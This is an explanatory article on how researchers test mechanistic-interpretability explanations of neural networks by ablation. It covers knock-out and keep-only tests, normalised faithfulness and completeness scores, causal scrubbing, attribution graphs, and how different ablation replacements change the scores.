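# Scoring explanations of a neural network's internals by ablation, and comparing the scores with random ablations

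## What does it mean to test an explanation by ablation?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. A typical explanation attributes a behaviour to a small set of parts. For example, a few of the hundreds of units in a model might supply the right name at the end of a sentence. Ablation is the standard test of such an explanation. A researcher replaces the output of some parts with values that carry less information about the current input, runs the rest of the network as usual, and measures how the final output changes. If the explanation is right, ablating the parts it identifies should destroy the behaviour, and ablating everything else should leave it mostly intact. Because ablating almost any part of a network has some effect, researchers often repeat the experiment on randomly chosen parts and compare the results.

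### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that could come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual account of the steps in between. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a vector for the token itself. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result, so at any depth the stream is the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into the scores for the next token, called logits. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction.

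The attention heads in a layer work in parallel and move information between token positions. For example, a head can move information about a name near the start of a sentence to the end. The layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this literature, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Because each head's output is added to the stream, a researcher can overwrite one head's output without changing those of the other heads in its layer, though all later components will receive a changed stream.

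A component, or node, is any part that a researcher can intervene on separately. Researchers can use whole heads and MLP blocks as components, or divide the MLP blocks more finely into neurons, each a single number computed inside the block. The five models that Li and Subramani studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) have between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

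Neurons are not always convenient units either. On a common view, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features share neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is an SAE latent, and researchers can ablate it like any other component. They hope that latents correspond to concepts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that training ensures only that the description is sparse and reconstructs the activations well, not that it is the only possible one.

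### Two tests on one sentence

The sentence "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" is an example of indirect object identification from *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024). The next word should be "Mary", since John is giving the apple. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 template-generated sentences of this kind, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of them.

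Wang and colleagues' explanation involves 26 attention heads. Some of these detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from "John". The "Name Mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

A set like this is called a circuit. It contains the components, and sometimes the connections between them, that produce a behaviour according to the explanation. The rest of the network is the circuit's complement. The contents of the complement depend on how finely the researcher divides the model. Wang and colleagues counted each attention head at each token position as a separate node, and by that count their circuit covers 1.1% of the nodes. They ablated only attention heads and left the MLP blocks running throughout.

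In a *keep-only test*, the researcher feeds in the sentence, ablates the complement, and checks whether the circuit alone still puts "Mary" ahead of "John". This is a test of sufficiency. Wang and colleagues ablated a head by substituting its average output over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. The average preserves the fact that a name belongs in that place and loses which name it was. (Setting the output to zero is a cruder alternative.)

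A *knock-out test* checks whether the circuit is necessary. The researcher instead ablates the circuit, leaves the complement running, and checks whether Mary's lead disappears.

An explanation can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose the network contains two duplicate mechanisms for finding "Mary", each good enough by itself, and the explanation covers only one. The explanation passes the keep-only test but fails the knock-out test, because the other mechanism still finds "Mary". Now suppose the behaviour needs two heads working together and the explanation mentions only one. Ablating that head ruins the behaviour, so the explanation passes the knock-out test, but it fails the keep-only test because the head can't do the job alone. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls these arrangements OR gates and AND gates, and warns that evidence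 of necessity and evidence of sufficiency do not imply each other. A claim to have found the whole mechanism therefore needs both kinds of evidence.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Both tests are meant to establish faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The story about the 26 heads is very plausible. A person asked to solve the task by rule might do roughly the same thing, crossing out the name that occurs twice and giving the other one, but this resemblance is not evidence of how GPT-2 solves it.

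Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasons that had no part in the prediction, which may be the worst case. They think asking people to rate explanations does not help, because someone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model.

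An explanation's usefulness also doesn't show that it reflects how the model makes decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection to how the model makes its own.

Removal tests avoid this problem because their results don't depend on whether anyone finds the explanation convincing. Before it became common to remove internal parts, researchers erased words from the input. They expected the model's decision to change when they erased the words an explanation marked as important, and to stay the same when they erased the unimportant ones. Knock-out and keep-only tests apply the same idea to heads and neurons.

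Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, not as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it must lose information and will be wrong on some inputs, and a critic can always find one. Ablation suits a graded measure, and researchers now also use "faithfulness" in a narrower sense, to mean a score for the share of the behaviour that survives the keep-only test.

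### Active components and influential components

Recording which components are active when the model answers "Mary" is easier than ablating them, but it can credit components that work against that answer. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small whose output lowers the score of whichever name they attend to. When the researchers overwrote what these heads send to the output, Mary's lead over John grew. These heads attend to the names much as the Name Movers do, so their attention patterns alone would suggest that they help produce the right answer.

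Joshi and colleagues explain that a component's activity may predict a behaviour well only because of confounding, where an earlier layer drives both. Such a prediction shows association, the lowest rung of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The higher rungs are intervention and then counterfactuals, and evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. Ablation is an intervention, so it can at least rule out the case where a component plays no part in producing the behaviour.

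The same warning applies to probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property (a word's part of speech, say) from a network's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by removing properties from the representations of BERT, an earlier language model. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the task depended on it.

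Experiments on single neurons give similar results. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) audited 17 language models and found that forcing the neuron most selective for a concept to activate degraded the text without introducing the concept.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reported that a unit's selectivity for one class of image was a poor guide to how much its removal hurt an image classifier. A reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), confirmed that removing one unit barely changes accuracy averaged over all classes, but found that it can greatly reduce accuracy on a few of them. For instance, removing a unit selective for beds made the network much worse at recognizing bed-related classes. The first paper's result therefore depended partly on the choice of measure.

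Correlations can still be good enough for predicting how a model will respond to new inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) defends this use and compares it with genetics, where correlational studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance. But a correlation cannot support the claim that a circuit *produces* a behaviour, and most circuit explanations are claims of that kind.

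### Measuring the change in the output

"The behaviour survives" has to become a number, and researchers have several to choose from.

| Measure | In the running example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of sentences in which the right name is the top prediction | Misses any change that does not alter the top prediction |
| Log-probability | log p(Mary) | Rises with anything that favours names in general; hardly moves once the model is nearly certain |
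| Logit difference | logit(Mary) − logit(John) | Ignores all other tokens |
| KL divergence | Σ p(t) log [p(t)/q(t)] over all tokens t, where p is the original distribution and q the distribution after ablation | Counts changes that have nothing to do with the task |

The logit difference has a simple meaning. A model converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, and the total cancels when one compares two tokens, so

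logit(Mary) − logit(John) = log [p(Mary) / p(John)].

Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in the intact model. At that value, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. If an ablation cuts the difference to 1, the ratio falls to about 2.7, but accuracy may not change because "Mary" can still be the top prediction.

Probabilities also distort the size of an effect. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, as Heimersheim and Nanda note. They trust the logit difference most when measures disagree, because components add to the residual stream and their effects on logits are also roughly additive. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that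 work against the right answer.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small is 79.7% accurate at this task, far below the 99.3% reported by Wang and colleagues. The likely reason is that the higher figure counts an answer as correct if "Mary" is more probable than "John", while accuracy in the usual sense requires "Mary" to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, including "the" and "him". Wang and colleagues found that the model gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. Differences between the sets of sentences may also explain some of the gap.

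Unlike the other measures, KL divergence doesn't need a right answer. It compares the model's whole output distribution before and after the ablation, and penalises a change in either direction. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to test faithfulness without human-provided labels, because an explanation should cover the model's mistakes as well as its successes. But KL divergence also counts a shift from "the" to "a", whether or not that shift has anything to do with Mary and John.

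### Why a drop needs a comparison

A part of the model may not be what identifies indirect objects, even if knocking it out makes Mary's lead vanish in the running sentence. The first MLP block of GPT-2 small is an example. Wang and colleagues found that the model still did the task well when they knocked out any other single MLP block, but did badly when they knocked out the first. An explanation that credited this block with finding indirect objects would therefore pass a knock-out test, but it would be wrong, or at least badly misleading, because the block strongly affects GPT-2's output whatever the task, as Zhang and Nanda observe. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) makes the general point that a component can matter for producing fluent text and have no special connection to the variable under study.

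A logit difference close to zero doesn't show whether an ablation removed only the name-finding mechanism or broke the whole model. The difference will also be close to zero if the broken model gives nearly equal scores to all tokens.

Keep-only tests have a related weakness, because a circuit that contains most of the network will preserve most behaviours. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore judge a circuit's performance against its size. They consider a circuit that achieves 80% of the performance with 1% of the components more impressive than one that achieves 90% with 10%.

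Li and Subramani argue that removing any set of components reduces a network's capacity, so a knock-out test can be expected to show some loss in performance even if none of those components has anything to do with the task. A 30-point drop in accuracy could be strong evidence for a circuit or no evidence, depending on how much accuracy drops when the researcher removes an equal number of other components picked at random.

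## How is an ablation effect turned into a faithfulness score?

An ablation experiment produces a raw measurement, for example a logit difference of 2.9 with only the circuit running. To judge that number, a researcher needs the same measurement from the intact model, and usually also from the model with everything ablated. A faithfulness score combines these measurements into one number. The formula differs between papers, and the same name is sometimes used both for scores where higher means more faithful and for scores where lower does.

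### Three criteria for the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for their 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. All three are computed from F, the average logit difference between the right and wrong names. F(M) is its value for the whole model M, and F(C) is its value with only the circuit C running.

Faithfulness is the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) is the whole model's logit difference and F(C) is the circuit's. A smaller gap means a more faithful circuit. The model's logit difference is 3.56 and the circuit's is 0.46 lower, so the circuit keeps 87% of it.

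A small gap cannot reveal a duplicate mechanism that the circuit leaves out. For the completeness criterion, the researcher picks a set K of heads from the circuit, removes K from both the circuit and the whole model, and computes

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

This incompleteness score should be small for every possible K. Suppose the circuit includes only one of two duplicate mechanisms, and let K be the entire circuit. Removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, so the circuit fails the task, but the model without K still succeeds by using the other mechanism. The score is therefore large, which shows that the circuit is missing a mechanism.

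A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check every K. Wang and colleagues instead tried ten random subsets, each functional class of heads (all the Name Movers, for instance), and ten subsets from a greedy search that changed K one node at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The random subsets and the classes gave small gaps. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is not complete by their own strictest test. The subsets it found usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

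The minimality criterion guards against padding a circuit with heads that do nothing. For each head v there should be some set K such that, once K is gone, removing v as well makes a difference:

|F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|.

The set K matters because a head with duplicates can look useless until the duplicates are removed. Every head in the circuit passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference (about 0.04 logits). This threshold is low, and the researchers could choose a different K for each head, so passing shows only that each head matters for some choice of K.

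They also scored a simpler circuit, which lacked the two heads that work against the right answer and the "Backup" heads that take over when the Name Movers are removed. Its gap from the whole model was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it would have scored better on faithfulness alone. Tests that removed random subsets or whole classes of heads easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, although the greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

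Many later papers drop the search over subsets. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) cites the concern that sampling too few subsets gives unreliable results, and instead removes the whole circuit at once and measures what the rest of the model can still do. This is the plain knock-out test, which checks only the case where K is the entire circuit. It takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it would have missed the failures that the greedy search found by removing only part of the circuit.

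### The normalised score

Raw gaps are hard to compare across tasks, because a gap of 0.46 is small when the model scores 3.56 and enormous when it scores 0.5. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used a score with fixed reference points. Let m(C) be the average result with only the circuit running, m(M) the result for the whole model, and m(∅) the result for the "empty circuit", with every component ablated. Then

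faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

Marks and colleagues ablated a component by setting it to its average over the dataset. The empty circuit therefore carries information about the kind of sentence, but not about the particular sentence. Subtracting m(∅) removes the part of the circuit's performance that the model can achieve with that general information alone.

Completeness is the same formula applied to the complement:

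completeness = [m(M without C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of scores. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Confusingly, a lower completeness score means a more complete circuit.

Suppose the whole model has a logit difference of 3.5, and 0.5 remains when everything is ablated, which leaves 3.0 to explain. If the circuit alone has a logit difference of 2.9, its faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) / 3.0 = 0.8. If the model without the circuit has a logit difference of 1.1, completeness is (1.1 − 0.5) / 3.0 = 0.2. Without subtracting the 0.5, the circuit would seem to keep 83% of the behaviour (2.9 / 3.5) and the rest of the model 31% (1.1 / 3.5). Wang and colleagues calculated their reported 87% without this subtraction.

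The two scores add up to 1 in this example, but they don't always. The table uses the same model and baseline, and adds the two kinds of arrangement in which one test passes and the other fails.

| What the circuit covers | Circuit alone | Circuit removed | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the mechanism | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| One of two duplicate mechanisms | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
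| One of two heads that work only together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The duplicate mechanism would look like a perfect explanation if a paper reported only faithfulness, and so would half of a pair if it reported only completeness.

The choice of baseline changes what a score of 0 means. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) replaced activations outside the circuit with those from a "corrupted" input, and assigned a score of 0 to the model's result on that input. For "The keys on the cabinet", the corrupted input is "The key on the cabinet", after which the model prefers "is" to "are". Suppose the model's preference for "are" is 3.5 on the original sentence and −3.5 on the corrupted one. A circuit that leaves the model with no preference would get a faithfulness of 0.5. If the baseline were near zero instead, the same circuit would get about 0.

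Hanna and colleagues' baseline for the indirect object task is near zero, because their corrupted sentences replace the second "John" with a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The same formula can therefore make a high score easier to reach on one task than on another. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that recover at least 85% of performance with 1–2% of the model's edges (the connections between components), but the performance that an 85% score represents depends on whether the baseline is indifference or the opposite answer.

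Names vary as well, so whether a faithfulness of 0.1 is good or bad depends on the paper. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which traces refusal and sycophancy in language models, scores the knock-out test by the share of performance *lost*, which is 1 minus completeness. The example circuit would get 0.8, and higher would be better. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), "faithfulness" is the KL divergence of the circuit's output from the whole model's, so 0 is perfect and there is no upper limit.

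### Scores above 1 and below 0

The normalised faithfulness score can be below 0 or above 1. If the example circuit scored 4.1 by itself, its faithfulness would be (4.1 − 0.5) / 3.0 = 1.2. Faithfulness exceeds 1 when the complement contains components that work against the right answer, such as the two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of whichever name they attend to, because ablating them raises the score for the right answer.

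The way researchers select a circuit can produce scores above 1. Hanna and colleagues note that choosing the edges with the most positive effects would give a better-performing circuit but discard important components whose effects are negative, so they rank edges by absolute effect. If the goal is to explain the model, a score of 1.2 is as far off as 0.8, because the circuit leaves out something the model does.

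A faithfulness score below 0 means that the circuit does worse than no circuit. If the example circuit alone scored −0.1, its faithfulness would be −0.2. This can happen when a circuit includes a component that favours the wrong name but leaves out the components that normally outweigh it.

Negative scores occur in practice. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for indirect object circuits in GPT-2, each containing 5% of the model's edges, selected by a gradient-based method. The circuit found using ordinary two-person sentences scored 0.07 on such sentences, and the circuit found using three-person sentences scored −0.85 on those. Both circuits fail, but rounding the second score up to 0 would hide that the second circuit pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

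Some researchers prefer a score that stays within limits. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for circuits behind the answer to a single prompt, uses one that reduces to

1 − min(|1 − faithfulness|, 1).

The bounded score treats deviations in both directions alike, so circuits with faithfulness 0.8 and 1.2 both get 0.8, and anything below 0 or above 2 gets 0. This prevents errors from cancelling in an average. Two prompts with faithfulness 0.4 and 1.6 have a perfect mean of 1, but each gets a bounded score of 0.4. However, the bounded score doesn't show whether a circuit overshot or undershot. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* instead reports values above 100% without clipping them.

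Scores can also exceed 1 in the knock-out test, because removing a circuit can do more damage than ablating everything. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore caps the removal effect at 1. The paper also points out that faithfulness above 1 improves the result under one common summary across circuit sizes, the area under the faithfulness curve, but worsens it under another, the area between the curve and 1.

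### How many neurons does a faithful circuit need?

Normalised scores let researchers compare ways of dividing up a model. Marks and colleagues compared SAE latents with neurons in Pythia-70M, a small language model, when it chose verbs to agree with their subjects. Fewer than 100 nodes in the latent-based circuits accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Removing a few latents eliminated the behaviour, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be removed for the same effect.

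An SAE does not reconstruct activations perfectly, and the researchers counted the leftover error as a node that a circuit could include. They acknowledge that comparing an error node with a single neuron is unfair, because each error node contains a large amount of unexplained activity. Removing the errors for the residual stream severely hurt the model's performance.

Circuits small enough for people to read may also be much less faithful than the best ones. Marks and colleagues chose a strict threshold to keep the number of nodes manageable in a detailed study of sentences like "The athlete that the managers like". The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Its explanation of how the model tracks whether the subject is singular or plural may be correct, but it accounts for about a fifth of the performance.

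Arora and colleagues argued that the earlier comparison had used the wrong neurons. An MLP block computes a large set of numbers, passes each one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results by a matrix to produce the output that it adds to the residual stream. Earlier work had treated each coordinate of that output as a neuron. Arora and colleagues used the numbers from before this multiplication. They suggest that these make better units because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons.

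They tested this on the same agreement task with Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 sentence pairs to select components and 40 held-out pairs to score the resulting circuits. They ranked components by their estimated effect on the logit difference, kept the top k, and set the rest to their averages. Circuits made of the numbers before mixing were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

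Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE latents by changing the ranking method. They had been using integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between an altered activation and the original one. Relevance patching, or RelP, instead computes one gradient through a version of the model with linear stand-ins for its nonlinear operations. With RelP, about 200 neurons reached both near-perfect faithfulness and near-perfect completeness. *RelP* (2025) had also reported that the method found more faithful neuron circuits than integrated gradients did on Pythia-70M. The linear stand-ins affect only the ranking, since Arora and colleagues ran the final ablations on the original model.

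The advantage over output coordinates also appeared in two Gemma 2 models. In Llama, the main findings held when the researchers selected neurons without paired sentences, and when they set ablated neurons to zero instead of to their average values.

Selecting the connections between neurons was harder. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness. A wiring diagram with that many edges is too large for a person to read, unlike a list of 200 neurons.

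Only MLP neurons count as nodes in this test, so the attention heads keep running in every condition, including the baseline. The near-perfect faithfulness of the 200 neurons therefore means that they account for nearly everything the MLP neurons contribute to the choice of verb, not that they can determine the verb on their own.

To see whether neurons also have understandable roles, Arora and colleagues tested a model on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method identified 257 neurons for this prompt, from which they selected 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Rescaling each group's activations changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except the one labelled "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. For most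 of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron associated with state capitals could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. Faithfulness scores cannot provide this kind of evidence because they depend only on which parts a circuit contains, regardless of what each part is supposed to do.

### Causal scrubbing

A keep-only test leaves the components inside the circuit working normally, so it would give the same score whether a researcher said that a head detects duplicate names or that it detects verbs. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, introduced a stricter method that also tests claims about what the components represent.

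The researcher first writes the explanation as a small diagram of computations and matches each step to a part of the network. Suppose a network receives three numbers and must decide whether either of the first two is greater than 3. In the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the two checks, while part C and the third number play no role.

If this hypothesis is right, many activations should be interchangeable. When the network is processing (5, 6, 7), the researcher can replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because both inputs start with a number greater than 3. Part C's activation can come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that the hypothesis permits at once, working back from the output and drawing new inputs at random for each branch. The network may end up combining activations from dozens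 of different inputs, but it should still give the right answer if the hypothesis is correct.

The score is again a position between two reference points. The original network's loss (its average error) counts as 100%, and the loss after randomly shuffling the correct labels counts as 0%.

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to the hypothesis, three heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them each check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one, and the third checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. Adding a detailed account of how the first two heads work gave a score of 88%, and adding one for the third head gave 84%. The score fell to 72% with both accounts included, since a more specific hypothesis permits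 more replacements and so has more ways to fail.

The second test concerned induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. In a two-layer model, the usual simple account of these heads recovered only 35% of the performance. The researchers then allowed the heads to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, added routes for information from the first layer, and treated three heads in that layer as special cases. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%. Part of this gain came from loosening the hypothesis, since each added route protects some information from replacement. A causal scrubbing score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how specific the hypothesis is.

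Passing the test does not prove a hypothesis. If two features always occur together in the data, the method can't distinguish a detector for one from a detector for the other. A hypothesis can also look better than it is because it leaves out components that suppress the behaviour, which is also why normalised faithfulness can exceed 1. And when two activations contain errors that reinforce each other, replacing them with activations from different inputs can make the errors partly cancel, which improves the network's performance.

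*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained with few connections so that their circuits would be easy to understand. Even with these models, in early experiments, one of the two conditions of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy than a test with average activations. The researchers used average activations and left full causal scrubbing to future work.

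In a comment a few months after publication, one of the method's authors wrote of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 95% would suggest that an explanation was basically correct, but a score around 50% could mean either that it was mostly right with small omissions or that it was too incomplete to be useful. The author proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. Replying to a later comment, an author defended the method's record on very small networks, where explanations of how a model does modular arithmetic had held up well.

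Ordinary faithfulness scores have the same problem. A circuit with a score of 0.8 might handle every input slightly worse than the model does, or handle most inputs perfectly and fail on the rest.

### Testing a ranking of components

Some explanations rate the importance of every component instead of specifying which components belong to a circuit. A researcher can test these by ablating the components one at a time and checking whether the ones rated highly important have large effects.

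In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built a replacement model, in which a learned dictionary of features replaces the MLP blocks. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Only a few features are active on any given token.

For each prompt, they froze the attention patterns and added back whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The resulting local version of the model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. They can also use it to draw a graph in which each edge shows how much one feature contributes directly to another feature or to the output.

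A feature can affect the output through many intermediate steps, so direct edges understate its importance. To correct for this, the researchers took the absolute value of every edge and rescaled the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting table of edges, then total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. A covers direct paths, A² covers paths with two steps, and so on. For example, suppose feature 1 supplies 0.1 of the output's input directly and half of the input to feature 2, which supplies 0.4 of the output's input. The influence of feature 1 is 0.1 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.3, three times its direct edge.

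Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs. Total influence predicted this effect best, followed by the direct edge to the output and then the size of the feature's activation. This is further evidence that highly active components are not necessarily the ones that matter.

The researchers also tested the graph's predictions of how features affect one another. They ablated each feature and recorded how the activations of downstream features changed. The Spearman correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.72. This statistic compares two rankings, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship, so pairs with a high predicted influence tended to show large effects. Because predicted influence has no sign, the researchers compared it with the absolute size of the change.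 The correlation therefore can't show whether the graph correctly identifies which features excite others and which inhibit them.

Some of the agreement may also come from the design of the experiment. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the set-up nearly guarantees direct effects between features when attention patterns are frozen. An edge is the source feature's activation times a fixed weight, and the intervention changes that activation and passes the change through the same weight. If the researcher applies the intervention up to the layer where the target feature reads its input, the test is certain to confirm the direct effect. The informative part of the test is whether the graph also predicts knock-on effects, in which feature 1 changes feature 2, which then changes feature 3 or the output. The figure of 0.72 does not separate direct effects from knock-on effects.

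The replacement model is also least reliable for knock-on effects. The researchers made matching changes to the replacement model and the original, and compared how the activations of each responded. One layer later, the two responses pointed in fairly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences then grew with each layer, and the responses could differ much more in size than in direction. This happened even though the attention patterns were frozen in both models, which removes one source of disagreement.

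*Circuit Tracing* also reports a "completeness score", which differs from the knock-out score. It measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features in the graph instead of unexplained error, and higher is better. One graph pruned to 55 nodes scored 0.70. *Circuit Tracing* calculates the score from the graph's edges without ablating anything in the original model, so the score shows how much of the replacement model's computation the graph accounts for but does not establish whether the original model works the same way.

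## Which measurement choices change the score?

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit keeps 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders scored the same circuit with other reasonable kinds of ablation and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%. They varied details such as the value that replaces an ablated activation, the token positions where they replaced it, and whether they ablated whole components or the connections between them.

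### What replaces an ablated activation

The simplest replacement is zero. A head that outputs zero adds nothing to the residual stream, so zero ablation is suited to testing what the model could do without that component. But if a head adds nearly the same vector for every sentence, and later layers depend on that vector, zeroing the head may do great damage even though the head carries no information about Mary or John. Zero is also an arbitrary choice, since a component may never output anything close to it.

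Mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues used, keeps what is constant across a set of inputs and removes what varies. It therefore suits the narrower question of which components supply the details of a particular sentence, given that the input is a sentence of this kind. The answer depends on the set. If the average is taken over ordinary web text instead of sentences that all call for a name, the ablation also removes most of the information that a name comes next. The average can also be a value that the component never produces, for example when its activations form a ring and their average is at the empty centre.

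Resampling replaces the component's activation with its activation on a different input. The replacement is a value the component actually produces, but it carries information about the other input. Miller and colleagues give an example from Pythia 2.8B, a language model that can recall whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it picked the right sport about a third of the time, as random guessing would. When they instead resampled activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, it was never right, because the replacements pointed to the wrong sport. The difference between 33% and 0% comes from information that resampling added, not from removing more of the model's own information.

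A fourth option is random noise. In one method for locating stored facts, researchers add noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, such as "Eiffel Tower", and then restore one group of components at a time to see which groups bring back the answer. Noise blurs the original information without fully removing it, and can produce vectors unlike any the network normally receives. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson compared noise with a constant replacement vector in GPT-2-XL. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6% on intact prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant, so some information about the subject had probably survived the noise. The choice also affected where the fact seemed to be. Restoring the best group of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered 20.2% of the lost probability after noise,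 but 42.6% after the constant.

### Losing information and adding misleading information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion, the effect they want an importance score to measure, removes information that later layers need. For example, replacing a Name Mover's output deprives them of the information that the answer is "Mary". Spoofing gives later layers false information. An output resampled from a sentence about Tom and Anna makes the model process the input partly as if it were about them. If other heads still pass on information about Mary, the later layers receive a combination that may never have occurred in training, and their response can be incoherent.

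Their method, optimal ablation, keeps spoofing as small as a constant replacement allows. It sets the component to the value a* that does the least damage on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises g(a), where g(a) = E[L(output with the component set to a, original output)].

Here L measures how far the output has moved, for example by KL divergence, and E is the average over inputs. No replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage than a*. Zero ablation does damage g(0), and mean ablation does damage g(mean). Resampling picks a at random, so its expected damage is an average of g over many values, which cannot be below the minimum, g(a*). Each of these methods deletes all the information the component carried about the current input, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond g(a*) to spoofing.

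By this measure, spoofing accounts for most of the effect found with older methods. Li and Janson ablated the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time on the indirect object task. For the median component, optimal ablation had 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation, 17.7% of that of resampling and 11.1% of that of zero ablation.

The methods also rank components differently. Li and Janson compared each method with a reference, the effects of replacing activations with those from a paired sentence that differed only in its names. They chose this reference because such closely matched sentences cause little conflict. The rank correlation with it was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

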